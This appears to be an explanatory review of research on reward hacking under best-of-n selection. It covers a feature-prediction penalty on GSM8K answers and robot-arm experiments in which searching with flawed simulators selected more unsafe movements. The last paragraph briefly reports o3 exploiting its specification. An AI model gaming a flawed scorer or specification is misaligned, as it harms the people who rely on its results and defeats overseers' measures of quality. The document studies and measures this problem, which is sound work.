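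A reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers, its internal features, before it produces a score. The penalty is the squared error of a second network that learned to predict these features on answers to GSM8K training questions. Because the error depends on how familiar the features are, it can be low for an improbable wording or high for a fairly probable answer, so the penalty isn't surprisal either.

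Accuracy at 512 candidates on GSM8K reached 81.0% when the second network learned to predict the reward model's own features. It never exceeded 74.9% when the network learned to predict the output of a network with random weights, a standard way to detect novelty. Second networks with the full architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones but gave slightly lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the full networks also predicting the features of strange answers well.

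In one example, the penalty dropped a long, wrong answer about laundry from near the top of 1,000 candidates to 996th place. The answer also lacked the final-answer line that the prompt had asked for. Yu and colleagues say that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but some break the required format, and that the penalty filters out the ones that break it. Some of the gain in accuracy therefore probably comes from better formatting. An exploit in the right format might not be unusual enough for the penalty to lower its rank.

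They also compared their penalty on GSM8K with three methods that change the distribution: chi-squared regularisation, soft best-of-n and a version of best-of-n that draws a random number of candidates. They report that the penalty was the most stable as the number of candidates grew, and that combining it with the other methods was about as stable as using it alone. They consider chi-squared regularisation too cautious because it holds back all unusual answers equally, including good ones. Block co-authored both the penalty and chi-squared regularisation, so this criticism does not come only from competitors. However, the comparison covers only GSM8K, and the penalty was trained on that benchmark's training questions.

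Their theorem doesn't explain the measured decline. It assumes that answers follow a bell curve and that the reward model's error is independent of true quality. Under those assumptions, plain best-of-n captures a fixed share of the possible gain, so its results improve with every extra draw instead of declining. The penalty improves them further.

### Robots that choose among simulated actions

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu et al., 2026) tested best-of-n on π0.5, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and proposes short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of up to 75 proposals and scored each for safety and progress. The robot followed the highest-scoring proposal for five control steps, and then the process repeated. The experiment covered 60 tasks, such as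 placing an apple on a plate while avoiding obstacles or a person's hand, with ten runs of each task at every setting.

Khattar and colleagues gave the scoring simulator one of three deliberate errors. It misjudged object positions, with random noise of 10 centimetres in each direction, or it made the arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. An accurate simulator then rescored the selected movements. Over all tasks, the results were:

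| Selection | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| One proposal, no search | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, flawed simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, searching with a flawed simulator still helped a little, but it missed about half of the possible gain in safe completion and most of the gain in safety.

The reversals appeared in particular groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks near a person, with an arm that responded too strongly in the simulator, safe completions fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, so chance may have exaggerated the effect. A larger set of runs, which included the original ones, showed a similar fall from 77% to 64%. The predicted score also fell in this group, so it isn't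 a clear case of a search raising the predicted score while lowering real quality. Placing a frying pan is a clearer case, because the predicted score rose from 0.12 to 0.20 as the number of proposals rose from 5 to 75, while the accurate score fell from slightly above zero to slightly below.

The most useful measurement counts unsafe movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. For the simulator with noisy positions, Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions and applied a strict rule, which discarded every proposal with a predicted violation and chose among the rest by progress. The rule selected an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with 5 proposals and in 161 with 75. Part of the increase may come from harder decisions, because the count with 5 proposals leaves out 268 decisions where no proposal looked safe, while the count with 75 leaves out none. The count also rose for the simulators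 with the wrong arm response, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42.

Soft best-of-n helped somewhat, raising safe completions from 47.8% to 52.2% for the arm that responded too strongly, a gain of about one and a half standard errors if we treat the runs as independent. Refitting the weights on safety and progress gave mixed results. With noisy positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%. The fit maximised the average of the accurate safety and progress scores, and ignoring a very noisy safety prediction may well be the best way to do that. But it is a poor choice if avoiding violations matters more than that average.

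### From single answers to long plans

A direct test of the measures would record the KL divergence of the search, the surprisal of each output and whether that output was an exploit. The 2022 curves by Gao and colleagues show average true reward against KL divergence. Yu and colleagues plot the reward, prediction error and correctness of individual answers, and Khattar and colleagues label individual movements as safe or unsafe. None of these results includes surprisal. Adding it for language models would take little extra computation, since the software that samples an answer already calculates its probability. Researchers could then check whether, among answers with the same score, those with higher surprisal are wrong more often.

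With text and with robots, more selection by a flawed scorer turned up more of the scorer's mistakes, and the same probably holds for long plans. Khattar and colleagues cite work by Bakshi and Bose on planners that maximise rewards learned from people's preferences, where planning cut the true return by up to 76%. The traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks of Laidlaw and colleagues also involve long sequences of decisions, though all are simulations.

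The numbers are much less likely to carry over, because the divergence at which true reward peaks depends on the search method and the reward model. It has to be measured again for each new combination, which requires many outputs with known true rewards. That is practical for school mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but not for a plan whose results take months to appear.

Long plans also give a search more opportunities to select. The robot could make up to 40 choices in a run. Best-of-75 has a divergence of up to 3.3 nats per choice, so the total could reach 133 nats, and a limit on exploits based on that total would rule out almost nothing. Even if only 0.5% of choices were unsafe and the choices were independent, 18% of runs with 40 choices would include at least one unsafe choice. The robot observed the real state of the table before each new choice. A search that scores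 a complete plan in advance can't correct itself this way, so its prediction errors can build up from step to step.

Most of these experiments also used small or old models, and the usual failure was a wrong answer or a clumsy movement. They provide little evidence about plans from a model that exploits its specification without any search, as o3 did in Thaman's tests.
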